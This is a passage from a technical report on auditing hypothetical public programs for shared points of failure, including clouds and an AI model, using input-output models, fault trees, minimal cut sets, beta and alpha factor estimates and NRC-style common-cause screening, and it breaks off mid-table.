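Here *q* lists the inoperability of each function, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (completely stopped). The list *c\** contains the initial losses from outside the system, which Santos and Haimes treat as a fall in demand. *A\** is a table of dependencies, whose entry for functions *i* and *j* is the inoperability that each unit of inoperability in *j* causes in *i*. The product *A\*q* is therefore the loss that functions pass on to one another.

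Consider two functions, electricity and communications, with invented numbers. Communications loses half a unit for every unit that electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.2 units for every unit that communications loses. A storm directly disables 10% of the electricity function. The equation becomes

q(electricity) = 0.2 × q(communications) + 0.10

q(communications) = 0.5 × q(electricity).

Substituting the second line into the first gives q(electricity) = 0.1 × q(electricity) + 0.10, so electricity loses about 11.1% and communications about 5.6%. It is easy to follow the same result step by step. The initial 10% loss of electricity costs communications 5%. That costs electricity another 1%, which costs communications another 0.5%, and the effects soon become too small to matter. For many functions, a computer solves all the equations at once with

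q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*,

where *I* is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

The model is quick and transparent, and it includes feedback loops, which are hard to trace by hand. But it assumes that damage is proportional to loss, so losing 10% of a function always does a tenth of the damage of losing all of it, with no threshold at which a system suddenly stops. This basic version also leaves out time, so the damage it predicts could take an hour or a month to appear.

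A more serious problem for this kind of audit is that analysts usually derive the dependency table from spending data, because national statistics record purchases. Suppose log-in services account for 1% of Program B's spending, so an analyst sets the dependency at 0.01. If the identity service fails completely, the model predicts that B will lose 1% of its operation. But in the earlier example, B's staff would lose all access after eight hours. The right value for a long outage is therefore close to 1, which analysts could not determine from spending data.

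### RAND's economic map of the functions

Prier and colleagues' working paper is the fullest attempt among these studies to measure the links between the 55 functions. They matched the functions to sectors in a database from IMPLAN, a company that supplies economic data. Some functions, such as air transportation, were simple to match. Others covered several sectors, and sometimes two functions shared one, as "Supply Water" and "Manage Wastewater" did with the sector for water and sewage. In the hypothetical example, "Supply Water" belongs to Program B and "Manage Wastewater" to Program A, so sharing a sector would make the two programs look connected even if their water and sewage systems had nothing in common.

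Nine functions, including "Maintain Supply Chains", "Manufacture Equipment" and "Protect Sensitive Information", were too broad to match to particular industries. Six more were general government activities, and the RAND researchers gave each a value of exactly 1. These six include cyber incident management and the two functions closest to Program C, "Prepare for and Manage Emergencies" and "Provide Public Safety". The other 40 functions have estimates from particular industries.

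For each function, the researchers estimated a multiplier, the total economic value associated with a dollar of the function's output. They expected most of the harm from a disruption to fall on customers, so they used the Ghosh model, which follows output forward to them. The traditional Leontief model follows a disruption back to a function's suppliers.

| Function | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Transport Materials by Pipeline | 1.81 |
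| Provide Capital Markets and Investment Activities | 1.80 |
| Provide Radio Broadcast Access Network Services | 1.70 |
| Educate and Train | 1.64 |
| Provide Identity Management and Associated Trust Support Services | 1.43 |
| Distribute Electricity | 1.18 |
| Store Fuel and Maintain Reserves | 0.91 |

Radio and television broadcasting has a much higher multiplier than electricity distribution, although broadcasters cannot transmit without power. The multipliers measure the value that flows from each dollar, and Prier and colleagues warn that they do not rank the functions by their importance to society. A large function with a low multiplier can also have more total impact than a small one with a high multiplier. An official who used the table to decide what to protect could therefore make serious mistakes.

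The measures can also conflict. Prier and colleagues describe fuel storage as central in their network diagram, yet its multiplier is among the lowest. Their abstract lists "Operate Core Network" among the top functions, but its multiplier in their table is 1.51, lower than those of 13 other functions.

The figure for identity management has a more basic problem: the RAND table assigns that function to sector 439, which IMPLAN lists as "Funds, trusts, and other financial vehicles". The word "trust" in the function's name may explain the match, but investment trusts have little to do with verifying identities. The 1.43 figure therefore can't show what would happen if a log-in service failed. Similarly, "Support Community Health", which includes disease surveillance, has the multiplier for nursing and community care facilities. An auditor interested in Program A or B would need different data.

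Prier and colleagues also acknowledge that their data predate the pandemic and that their analysis does not account for one function replacing another, such as trucks partly replacing trains. Links measured in dollars may also omit dependence on software, shared locations and government policy. They recommend interviews and structured expert judgment to fill these gaps. These methods would suit an audit of AI models better than another economic table.

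### Starting from a hazard

RAND's work on climate change uses ratings of disruption instead of multipliers. *Assessing Risk to the National Critical Functions as a Result of Climate Change* examined 27 priority functions and eight hazards, including flooding, extreme heat and wildfire. Researchers rated the risk to each function from 1 (normal operations) to 5 (critical disruption on a national scale). RAND's 2023 update considered the years 2050 and 2100 under current and higher emissions, and the risk that failures would cascade between functions. It found that climate change could cause major or critical disruption to the water supply by 2100, according to WaterISAC (2024), an information-sharing group for the water sector.

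This design is closer to a diversity audit because it starts with a cause and rates its effects on many functions. An auditor could use the same scale to rate the effects of losing cloud X for a week or getting wrong answers from M for a month. The ratings would depend on judgment, but they could account for the importance of a cheap service that is hard to replace. They would still miss any dependency that the experts did not know about.

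### A comparison with a real disruption

Hruska and colleagues used the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021 to compare All-Hazards Analysis with a real event. The pipeline could carry 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day, 3.5 times the capacity of its only competitor. Matching that volume by land would have taken almost 3,600 rail cars and 12,500 tanker trucks. The researchers modeled the pipeline with its refineries, storage terminals and electrical substations, then switched off all of Colonial's facilities in the model.

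In the simulation, stored fuel reduced the initial effects, but significant shortages began in the region after three to four days unless people changed their behavior. In reality, some areas had shortages and higher prices, but the East Coast avoided sustained, widespread shortages. Hruska and colleagues attribute this mostly to fuel already in the terminals.

The model correctly showed that storage mattered, which supports recording how long supplies last. This result is weak evidence that the method can predict a disruption, because the researchers ran the simulation after the event, used some expert estimates, and had not validated the model with the pipeline's operator. They also did not compare predicted and actual shortages place by place. Prier and colleagues do not test their multipliers against a real disruption. The problem is common in this field. Hruska and colleagues cite a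 review of more than 120 publications that lists validation with limited data among the gaps in the research.

The simulation also began with the pipeline already closed, so it did not test whether the map could have shown how a cyberattack would close it. In the profile for a pump station, fuel and electricity are critical, but network connectivity is one level lower because workarounds exist. The cyberattack led the company to curtail operations on the whole pipeline, whereas an analyst using that profile might have expected a computer failure to leave the stations running with difficulty.

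## Fault trees and the smallest sets of failures that disable every program

A fault tree shows whether Program B stops when either cloud Y or X's identity service fails, or only when both do. A dependency graph has arrows from each of them to B, but the arrows don't distinguish these cases. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with one bad outcome, called the top event, and works down through its possible causes, joining them with gates. The outcome above an AND gate occurs only if everything below it occurs, while any one cause is enough at an OR gate.

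The case of the traveler with two alarm clocks can be drawn as a simple fault tree. She oversleeps only if both clocks fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures. Each plug-in clock fails if its mechanism breaks or the power goes off, so an OR gate joins those two causes under each clock. The power cut appears under both clocks, but it is one event, and it alone is enough to make her oversleep.

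Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. Its example is a computer that has two processing units and keeps working if one fails. Both units use the same power supply, so it appears under both in the tree. An analyst who entered it as two separate events would wrongly conclude that two power supplies had to fail before both units lost power.

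### Choosing the top event

In the hypothetical example, the top event is that Programs A, B and C all fail to deliver in the same week. The auditor has to define "fail to deliver" before she draws the rest of the tree. Suppose it means that a program produces no usable results for at least 24 hours. B's staff stay logged in for eight hours after X's identity service fails, so an outage at X has to last at least 32 hours to stop B for 24. The tree below counts only complete outages of X that last two days or more.

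Counting failures "in the same week" is also a choice. The three failures don't have to overlap, so a week in which A fails on Monday and C on Friday can count.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) advises analysts to set two limits on what they study. The external boundary determines how far out the analysis goes. If a telephone bell is too quiet to hear from another room, the analyst can probably stop at the telephone, but static on the line might come from much farther away. The limit of resolution determines how finely the analyst divides what is inside the boundary.

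For the three programs, the auditor leaves electricity and communications outside the external boundary and considers them separately. The auditor sets the limit of resolution so that the failure of X is a single event. As with the nodes of a graph, splitting X into its computing and its identity service would hide the shared failure, unless the auditor also added an event for whatever would stop both at once.

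### Building downward

The auditor next asks what would make each program fail, and continues until she reaches causes that she does not need to divide further. These are the basic events. The whole tree for the hypothetical example fits in four lines:

| Hypothetical event | Gate | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All three programs fail in the same week | AND | A fails; B fails; C fails |
| A fails | OR | a, X, M |
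| B fails | OR | b, Y, X, M |
| C fails | OR | c, X |

The small letters stand for each program's own faults, such as a broken sampling machine at A. The capital letters X, Y and M stand for outages at the two clouds and the AI model. M does not appear under C because C can run without that AI model. The tree leaves out the possibility that the AI model and C's model give wrong answers on the same cases, which needs a different kind of test.

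AND gates can also appear inside a program. If B's agency prepared emergency accounts for its staff, an outage at X would stop B only if those accounts failed too. The auditor would then replace X under B with an AND gate joining "X fails" and "emergency accounts fail". The tree above assumes that B has no such accounts.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. If X, M and c all happen, all three programs fail, so {X, M, c} is a cut set. But X alone would be enough, so M and c are unnecessary. A cut set with no unnecessary events, such as {X}, is called minimal.

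Analysts call the standard top-down way of finding these sets MOCUS, from "method of obtaining cut sets". It has two rules for replacing gates. For an AND gate, the analyst writes all the inputs in the same row. For an OR gate, she copies the row once for each input and puts a different input in each copy. On the example, the steps are:

1. Begin with the top event. It has an AND gate, so its inputs go in one row: A, B, C.
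2. Replace A. It has an OR gate with three inputs, which gives three rows: (a, B, C), (X, B, C) and (M, B, C).
3. Replace B, which has four inputs. Each of the three rows becomes four, making 12. The first row, for example, becomes (a, b, C), (a, Y, C), (a, X, C) and (a, M, C).
4. Replace C, which has two inputs. There are now 24 rows, and they contain only basic events.
5. Remove repeats within a row. The row (X, X, X) becomes {X}, and (M, M, c) becomes {M, c}.
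6. Delete every row that contains a whole shorter row, along with any duplicates. {X} eliminates 17 other rows, and {M, c} eliminates three more.

Four minimal cut sets remain: {X}, {M, c}, {a, b, c} and {a, Y, c}.

The number of rows grows quickly. Ten programs with five causes each would produce almost ten million rows before any deletions, so analysts use software for large trees. Ruijters and Stoelinga also review faster methods that store the logic more compactly.

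The fault tree shows a difference between X and M that the comparison of upstream lists in the previous section did not show, because both are connected to all three programs. An outage at X stops all three, while an outage at M stops A and B and leaves the government with no program only if C has a fault of its own in the same week.

A set with one member, such as {X}, is the most important thing an audit can find. Having three agencies, three contractors and three budgets gives no protection against the failure of X. The finding doesn't depend on any estimate of how often X fails.

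The choice of top event can change which sets have one member. Suppose the government would consider losing any two of the three programs an emergency. Fault trees can represent this with a voting gate, whose output occurs if at least a chosen number of inputs occur. With a two-out-of-three gate at the top, the minimal cut sets are {X}, {M}, {a, b}, {a, Y}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {Y, c}, so M is now a single point of failure as well.

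### Putting numbers on the tree

The following are invented probabilities for one week. X and Y each fail with probability 0.001, M with probability 0.01, and a, b and c each occur with probability 0.04. The basic events are independent of one another. The probability of a cut set is then the product of its members' probabilities:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
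| {X} | 0.001 | 0.001 | 68% |
| {M, c} | 0.01 × 0.04 | 0.0004 | 27% |
| {a, b, c} | 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.000064 | 4% |
| {a, Y, c} | 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.04 | 0.0000016 | 0.1% |

The total is about 0.0015. Adding the sets' probabilities slightly overcounts, because two sets can occur in the same week, but the exact figure (0.00146) is almost the same.

An official who knew only how often each program failed would underestimate the risk of losing all three at once. With these inputs, A and B each fail in 5.1% of weeks and C in 4.1%. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.0001, or one joint failure in about 180 years, while the tree gives one in about 13.

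The table also shows which improvements would help. If the agencies halved a, b and c by improving their own equipment, the probability of joint failure would fall by only about 18%, since most of it comes from X. Suppose instead that they left their equipment alone, and B's agency prepared emergency accounts that worked nine times out of ten. Four pairs, each consisting of X and one other failure, would replace {X} on the list, and the total would fall by 58%. This assumes that the emergency accounts don't also check passwords through X.

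### Adding causes that nobody can name

The calculation treats a, b and c as independent, which is probably too optimistic. The three contractors might have hired the same maintenance company or installed the same faulty update. The auditor can add any shared cause she finds as another basic event, and the next section covers how to search for them. Some will remain unknown, and reactor engineers have developed formulas to account for those.

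The simplest is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total probability of failure, *Q*, into two parts:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*.

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures that hit every component in the group at once, so β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the earlier example, three programs were each out of action 5% of the time, and a single shared cause accounted for one of those five percentage points, so β was 20%. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its analysts, notes that the model can be useful when there is little or no information about common-cause failures.

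Suppose that 5% of each hypothetical program's own faults come from an unknown cause, K, that stops all three. The probability of K is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and the probability of each independent fault, a, b and c, falls from 0.04 to 0.038. K goes under all three programs in the tree, so it becomes a new one-member cut set. The probability of joint failure rises from 0.0015 to 0.0034, and K contributes twice as much to it as X does.

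The difficulty is choosing β. This table shows how much the answer depends on it:

| Invented value of β | Probability of K | Probability that all three programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| 5% | 0.002 | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.0054 |

β should cover only causes missing from the tree. If the auditor took its value from records that included outages at X, she would count those outages twice.

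Analysts can also use the model to update probabilities after a failure. If A breaks down and they know only that the fault is one of its own, the probability that K is responsible rises from 0.002 to 0.05, which is β. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, derive this kind of update and describe two alternatives. An analyst can leave the other components' probabilities unchanged if evidence shows that the cause was confined to one component, or assume that every related component has failed too, which is simple but usually too pessimistic. For the hypothetical programs, successful tests of B and C soon after A's breakdown would justify the first alternative.

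The beta-factor model has no place for a cause that stops two components out of three. The alpha-factor model does. For a group of *m* components, it uses the formula

α*ₖ* = *nₖ* / (*n₁* + *n₂* + … + *nₘ*),

where *nₖ* is the number of recorded failure events in which exactly *k* components failed together. Suppose engineers have records of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. If 95 involved one pump, three involved two pumps and two involved all three, then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. NRC's own reactor models use this method, partly because analysts can calculate the values directly from such records.

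*Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) lists five sets of real values for groups of four components, in which the share of failure events that involved all four ranges from about 0.2% to almost 5%. It also shows that a hidden common fault persists for less time if engineers test the components on different dates and check all the others whenever one has failed. For a fault shared by three components, this can cut the average probability to as little as a third. The same might be true of detection programs whose faults stay hidden until someone tests them, as long as the tests would reveal the fault.

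### Programs that are not alike

Both models usually assume that the components in a group are identical, or at least equally reliable. This may be nearly true of four pumps of the same type in one reactor, but not of a wastewater laboratory, an intrusion detector and a message checker.

Without this assumption, the calculation gives contradictory results. Suppose the weekly probability of A's own faults is 0.04 and that of C's is 0.004. With β at 5%, the unknown cause K would have a probability of 0.002 when calculated from A's figures and 0.0002 when calculated from C's. But K is a single event that stops both programs, so it can't have two probabilities.

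NRC avoids the problem by grouping dissimilar components separately. Its analysts should generally put two kinds of diesel generator in separate groups if they differ enough to need separate failure data. NRC acknowledges that this can underestimate the risk, since the two kinds may still share maintenance practices or surroundings. An auditor who followed the same rule would put A, B and C in three groups of one, and the modeled probability of an unknown cause stopping them together would be zero.

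Different kinds of equipment can fail together. NRC describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump around its shaft. NRC nevertheless recommends that analysts not model this type of failure explicitly, because there is too little data for the result to be useful. That is reasonable for a regulator who needs defensible numbers, but an auditor looking for hidden connections should still list parts like the packing.

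Bäckström and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the RiskSpectrum risk-analysis software, recently added the Basic Parametric Model to the software, which avoids the symmetry assumption. The analyst enters the probability of a common failure directly instead of calculating it as a share of each component's failures. In the example with unequal programs, she might give K a probability of 0.0005. Subtracting this from each program's total leaves 0.0395 for A's independent faults and 0.0035 for C's. She can also leave the totals unchanged, which counts some failures twice but often makes little difference.

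This removes the contradiction, but the analyst still needs a source for the 0.0005. The model also assigns the same probability to every combination of the same size, so a failure shared by A and B is as likely as one shared by A and C. That seems unrealistic for the hypothetical programs. An analyst could in principle put one program in several overlapping groups, each with its own cause, but the current software version doesn't allow it.

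Other researchers are trying to include the causes of failures in the calculation. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines one such method, which divides common failures by cause. It would suit an audit well, because an auditor could count only the causes that her programs might share. Bäckström and colleagues report that a lack of data limits the method's use in practice, even for reactors.

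NRC's closest data to failures across separate public programs is probably its comparison of neighboring reactors. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Until better estimates are available, NRC tells its analysts to multiply the usual values by 0.1 when they consider failures across units. Applied to programs in different agencies, the same discount would reduce a β of 5% to 0.5%. That could be far too low for software, because the discount is based on physical equipment, and a faulty update can reach customers in every agency on the same day.

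### What the tree leaves out

A fault tree contains only the events that someone has entered. If the auditor had drawn the hypothetical tree using only what the agencies knew, B would fail only if b or Y did. With the same invented probabilities, the probability of joint failure would be 0.00012, about a twelfth of the figure from the full tree. Every minimal cut set would have at least two members, so the auditor, despite doing the arithmetic correctly, would have wrongly told the government that no single failure could stop all three programs. Vesely and colleagues warn that if a model is grossly wrong, the decision based on it will be too.

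She can at least mark the gaps with diamonds. In a fault tree, a diamond stands for an undeveloped event, a branch that analysts have not traced further, sometimes because they lack the information. A diamond under B labeled "log-in service, supplier unknown" would record the same gap as an "unknown" cell in a table of dependencies.

Standard fault trees also represent gradual decline less well than outages, because each event either happens or doesn't. Suppose M misses 2% of dangerous samples in January and 10% in June. The auditor would have to choose a threshold at which M counts as having failed, and the tree would show nothing wrong until M crossed it. Spare equipment and systems that operate differently at different times are also hard to represent. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, dynamic fault trees are the best known of the extensions researchers have developed for these cases.

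The probabilities mean much less when someone is trying to cause the failure. The figure of 0.0004 for {M, c} assumes that an outage at M and a fault in C coincide by chance. An attacker who could disable M at will would only have to wait for a week when C was down. If C has its own faults in 4% of weeks, that happens about twice a year. If the agencies protected X, the attacker could switch to whichever target was now easiest, so the probabilities of the other events would change.

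Even without an attacker, nobody can estimate the probability of a rare national event precisely. A weekly probability of 0.001 for X means one long outage in about 19 years. To measure that rate, an analyst would need many decades of records from a cloud service that hardly changed over that period. If the true value could be up to ten times lower or higher, the probability of losing all three hypothetical programs could be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.01.

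### Using the cut sets without probabilities

The four minimal cut sets are the same across that range because they depend only on the AND and OR gates. They also remain useful against an attacker, since they list the combinations of things he would have to disable. An auditor without reliable probabilities can therefore still report the sets, listing the smallest first.

A set's size is only a rough guide to its importance. If X failed with a weekly probability of 0.0001, {M, c} would contribute four times as much risk as {X}, even though it has two members. If the auditor has even approximate probabilities, she should look for such cases, and she can report a range instead of a single number.

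NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from doing more quantitative work. NASA relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986, when it recognized the importance of probabilistic analysis and fault trees. This history gives some reason not to discard a calculation because its result is unwelcome, though it doesn't show that better estimates would have prevented the accident.

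## Qualitative screening for common causes

In the previous section's fault tree, the cut set {a, b, c} contributed only 4% of the risk because the calculation treated each program's own faults as independent. Qualitative screening tests that assumption. The analyst looks for something the components have in common, such as a maintenance company, and asks whether one cause could affect all of them through it. Much of the method comes from the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988).

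### Why engineers screen before they calculate

A system with 100 components contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Any of these could in principle fail together, and for each one the analyst would have to consider fires, design errors, bad maintenance and many other causes. The second volume of NRC's *Procedures* (1989) concludes that nobody could examine every combination in a nuclear plant in detail.

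There are also too few data to do the sorting by calculation. NRC summarizes records of 2,654 actual or potential failures of valves, pumps, diesel generators and circuit breakers at US reactors from 1972 through 1981. Only 113 were common-cause events. Diesel generators had 22 of these in 394 reactor-years, or about one for every 18 years that a reactor operated. A single plant may therefore have no useful record of its own, so its analysts have to use records from other plants and decide whether each event could happen at theirs. An auditor of defense programs is unlikely to find comparable records at all.

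### The 1988 procedure

The procedure has four stages:

1. Analysts learn how the system works and build a fault tree or a similar model.
2. They identify *common-cause component groups*, which are sets of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause.
3. They add an event to the tree for the joint failure of each group and estimate its probability.
4. They calculate the result, test how much it depends on their assumptions, and report it.

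During screening (stage 2), analysts ask why the components might fail, what could make several fail together, and whether anything at this plant would prevent it. They then compare the components using a checklist that covers their type, use, manufacturer, internal conditions (such as pressure), surroundings, location, normal operating state, testing and maintenance.

Analysts should always put a plant's identical active components, such as pumps and valves, in the same group if they serve as backups for one another. Analysts often leave out passive components such as strainers, which have no moving parts. The NRC warns them to be careful with this shortcut because debris can block the strainers of several pumps at once.

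A rough calculation then shortens the list. For each group, analysts add a single event that fails all its members, assign it a deliberately high probability, and solve the tree. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a β of 10% for this purpose. If a group hardly affects the result even at this value, analysts need not study it further. In the hypothetical example, a β of 10% raised the probability of losing all three programs from 0.0015 to 0.0054, so the auditor would have to keep {a, b, c} and study it in detail.

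### Root causes and coupling factors

Suppose two components in the same room are sensitive to moisture. If both fail because the air becomes very humid, the humidity is the *root cause*. The shared room is the *coupling factor*, the property that let one cause reach both components. (The 1988 procedure uses the term "coupling mechanism".) Moving one component to another room would remove the coupling factor, although the humidity would remain.

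"Root cause" is a loose term. Humidity that causes a failure, for example, may come from a leaking pump, which may leak because of a badly fitted seal. Analysts have to decide how far back to go, usually far enough to see what would prevent the failure from happening again.

NRC also describes a case at a US plant where a safety injection system with spare pumps failed to start. The designers had chosen motors too small to open the valves against the pressure the pumps created. This design error was the root cause, and the coupling factors were that every pump had identical valves and the valves faced identical conditions. Routine tests had not revealed the problem before the plant needed the system. Tests of defense programs can have the same weakness. Three programs might each pass a test on an ordinary day but fail together in an emergency that overloads all of them.

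Staff can also create a coupling factor while fixing something else. At the Peach Bottom plant in 1977, staff connected the compressed-air systems that start diesel generators 3 and 4 to the system for generator 1 to correct an earlier failure. When they later took generator 1 out of service for maintenance, generators 3 and 4 lost their air, leaving only one of the four generators working. The original drawings would not have shown this connection, so an auditor should ask about temporary fixes and workarounds as well as the official design.

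NRC's later guide, NUREG/CR-5485, includes design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environmental conditions among the coupling factors. The 1988 procedure also considers shared operating procedures and locations. All of these have equivalents in defense programs:

| Coupling factor | Possible equivalent in defense programs |
|---|---|
| Design | The same AI model, software library or method of analysis |
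| Hardware | The same type of server, sensor or network equipment |
| Function | Similar jobs that become harder in the same conditions, such as sorting a sudden flood of reports |
| Installation | The same contractor, or the same default settings |
| Maintenance | The same maintenance company, update service or schedule |
| Procedure | The same written instructions, or one government order that applies to every agency |
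| Environment | The same kind of hostile input, or the same heat wave |
| Location | The same building, flood zone or cloud region |

Software needs particular attention because it falls under several of these headings. If two agencies install the same program, any design error in it will be present at both, even if their machines and installation methods differ. Agencies that run different programs may still depend on the same service for updates.

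### What analysts keep and what they drop

NRC sets out a series of six tasks for complex systems, known as the generic cause approach. The analyst starts with a long list of possible common causes and removes the less important ones as she learns more:

1. **List the causes and the components each could affect.** Analysts form groups of similar equipment, equipment that staff operate under the same procedures, and equipment in the same location.
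2. **Drop groups that add nothing important.** Suppose two pumps have identical valves in their outlet pipes, and the pipe that feeds both pumps contains another valve of the same type. The failure of that one valve already stops the system, so the joint failure of the other two adds little.
3. **Drop groups that cannot stop the system by themselves.** A design error in two electric pumps may not matter much if two steam-driven pumps can each do the whole job. The analyst has to be satisfied that the additional failures are unlikely.
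4. **Look for a source of each harsh environment.** If nothing in or near a room could flood it, the analyst can drop the flood.
5. **Find the minimal cut sets** that each remaining cause would complete.
6. **Study the survivors in detail**, using maintenance schedules, written procedures and a visit to the plant.

The visit can reveal a possible common cause or rule one out. Unsealed conduits, the tubes that carry cables between rooms, might let moisture from an upper floor reach equipment below. If a closer look shows that the conduits don't connect any equipment in the same cut set, the analyst can drop the problem.

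Some reasons for dropping a group apply poorly to software. In NRC's example, workers service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it. They would probably discover a mistake on the first pump before repeating it on the third. This reasoning works for software only if a test can reveal the mistake. A monthly check that a detection program is running would not reveal that it had stopped recognizing one kind of attack.

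The NRC also lets analysts rule out a maintenance error as a common cause if different people work on each component, because people differ in how they read instructions and cope with fatigue. But three teams can correctly install the same faulty update and end up with the same fault. An auditor who followed this rule literally would rule out many software problems because the agencies employ different staff.

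The third task also needs care if the government would treat the loss of two programs as an emergency. The NRC recognizes a similar problem in reactors, where a group that cannot disable one system may still matter in an accident involving several systems.

### Searching for shared labels

Engineers in Idaho automated part of this work in the 1970s with a program called COMCAN. The analyst labels each basic event in the fault tree with the causes and conditions that could bring it about, such as "moisture", "room 12" or "maintenance procedure 4". The program then looks for minimal cut sets whose events all share a label. Later programs, including COMCAN III, SETS and WAMCOM, do similar work.

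The computer can run the search by going through the cut sets one by one and comparing labels. Alternatively, it can take one label, set every event with that label to "failed" (which NRC describes as "turning on" the events), and check whether the top event occurs. Both give the same answer, because the top event can occur only if the failed events include every member of at least one cut set.

The cut set {a, b, c} is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that the auditor asks the three contractors about their equipment and gets these answers:

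| Hypothetical event | Maintenance | Security software | Updates | Flood zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: A's own faults | Firm P | Package G | Automatic | Riverside |
| b: B's own faults | Firm P | Package G | Automatic | None |
| c: C's own faults | Own staff | Package G | After one week | Riverside |

A label here means that at least some of the program's own faults could come from that source. Firm P is a label on a and b, so a mistake by the firm could stop A and B while C kept running. A flood at Riverside could stop A and C but not B. Package G is a label on all three events, so it is a possible common cause for the whole cut set. The agencies might never have mentioned it, because security software is a minor purchase that has little to do with pathogens or forged messages.

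Package G is only a candidate. The auditor still has to identify something that could go wrong with it and would stop all three programs within a week. If its developer released a faulty update, A and B might fail on Monday, but C's staff would probably hear about it before installing the update the following week. If an attacker found a hidden flaw in the package, C's delay in installing updates would not protect it.

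Firm P is worth examining even though it cannot stop all three programs by itself. Suppose its mistakes disable A and B together with a weekly probability of 0.002, an invented figure. C has a 0.04 chance of having its own fault that week, so the new cut set has a probability of 0.002 × 0.04, or 0.00008, compared with 0.000064 for three independent faults. The auditor would have missed this larger risk if she had kept only the labels common to every event.

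The search depends on complete records and consistent names, like the maps described earlier. If a label is missing, the auditor should therefore enter "unknown" and treat it as a possible match.

### Setting causes against protective measures

A protective measure either makes the root cause less likely or removes the coupling factor. Better training for Firm P's staff would prevent some mistakes at every site. Hiring a different firm for Program B would make a single mistake less likely to reach both A and B, though it would not prevent mistakes. NRC lists measures of both kinds, including separation of equipment, design reviews, staff training, quality control and well-designed tests.

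Analysts can set out these relationships in a matrix, with a row for each cause and a column for each protective measure. The cause-defense approach that Mitchell described, mentioned at the start of this report, is organized around such comparisons. The auditor fills in a cell by asking how far the measure would prevent this cause from disabling several programs. The judgments below are invented:

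| Hypothetical cause | Staggered updates | Different maintenance firms | Separate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to package G | Strong | None | None |
| Attack through a hidden flaw in G | None | None | None |
| Mistake by Firm P | None | Strong, or weak if both firms follow the same instructions | None |
| Flood at Riverside | None | None | Strong |

The auditor next checks which measures the programs have in place. For example, only C delays its updates. The delay is enough to keep a faulty update from stopping all three programs, but it doesn't protect A and B. She should ask for evidence of each measure, such as an update log, because a written policy may not match what staff do.

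None of these measures would help against an attack through a hidden flaw, so that row has "none" in every cell. The auditor could add a column for using different security software in one program, with a judgment of "strong" if the two products do not contain the same flawed part. Staggered updates might even make such an attack more damaging, because C would remain exposed for an extra week after the developer fixed the flaw. A measure can therefore protect against one cause and increase the danger from another, which is easy to miss if the auditor considers each cause separately.

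### The rule on diverse components

Whether this method would work on defense programs depends largely on how it treats components of different designs. NRC advises that, once analysts have grouped the identical active components, the assumption that diverse components are independent is generally "a good one" and that operating experience supports it. IAEA similarly says that fully diverse components are, "as a rule", not susceptible to common-cause failure.

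Both bodies make an exception for shared parts. NRC advises analysts not to assume that diverse components are fully independent if they contain identical parts. For example, if two pumps are identical except for the motors or turbines that drive them, analysts can treat each pump separately from its driver and put the pumps in a common-cause group. In its second volume, NRC adds that a shared set of operating procedures can link dissimilar components, and that a harsh environment can affect similar parts inside them.

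An analyst who examined each program's parts under this procedure would therefore find package G in programs A, B and C and group them. But an analyst in a hurry has little reason to look, because the programs have different purposes, contractors and product names and would appear diverse on most of the 1988 checklist. An unmodified screen would probably treat them as independent before anyone examined their parts.

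This shortcut makes more sense for reactors than for public programs. Reactor engineers usually have detailed drawings and know which parts each pump contains. They can see that a diesel generator and a battery work on different principles. In the hypothetical example, by contrast, B's agency may not know that its product calls M.

The supporting evidence is also narrower than it seems. NRC's 113 common-cause events are sorted by type of equipment, such as diesel generators or relief valves, which makes it harder to find failures that link one type to another. The records also date from before shared software was widely used. They give good reason to expect a pump and a battery to fail separately, but very little reason to expect two defense programs to do so if they run the same security package.

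Some nuclear analysts have gone further than the rule requires. A 1983 study of the Seabrook plant included common-cause failures for some diverse components as well as the identical ones. In the Sequoyah plant incident described in the previous section, two different kinds of pump failed because of their packing, which is another reason not to rely on the rule.

The opposite mistake is to treat every shared item as a serious common cause. Two programs may use the same brand of keyboard without any realistic danger that it will stop both. The NRC has since warned that uncertainty in this kind of modeling can sometimes lead analysts to overstate the potential for common failures, and can affect decisions. An auditor of defense programs should drop a shared item only after considering what could go wrong with it.

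### Judging diversity in digital systems

Nuclear regulators have had to apply this idea to software since plants began replacing analog controls with digital ones. In 1993, the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy that designers of digital protection systems should assess the effects of a common software failure. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant would need a diverse way to perform that function, or a different function that gave adequate protection.

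A 1994 guide for NRC, NUREG/CR-6303, has analysts divide a digital system into blocks and compare them on six attributes. Applied to Programs A and B in the hypothetical example, the comparison might look like this:

| Attribute | What analysts compare | Hypothetical Programs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology or overall approach | Different |
| Equipment | The hardware and its manufacturer | Mostly different, but B's log-in runs through cloud X |
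| Function | What each system does | Different |
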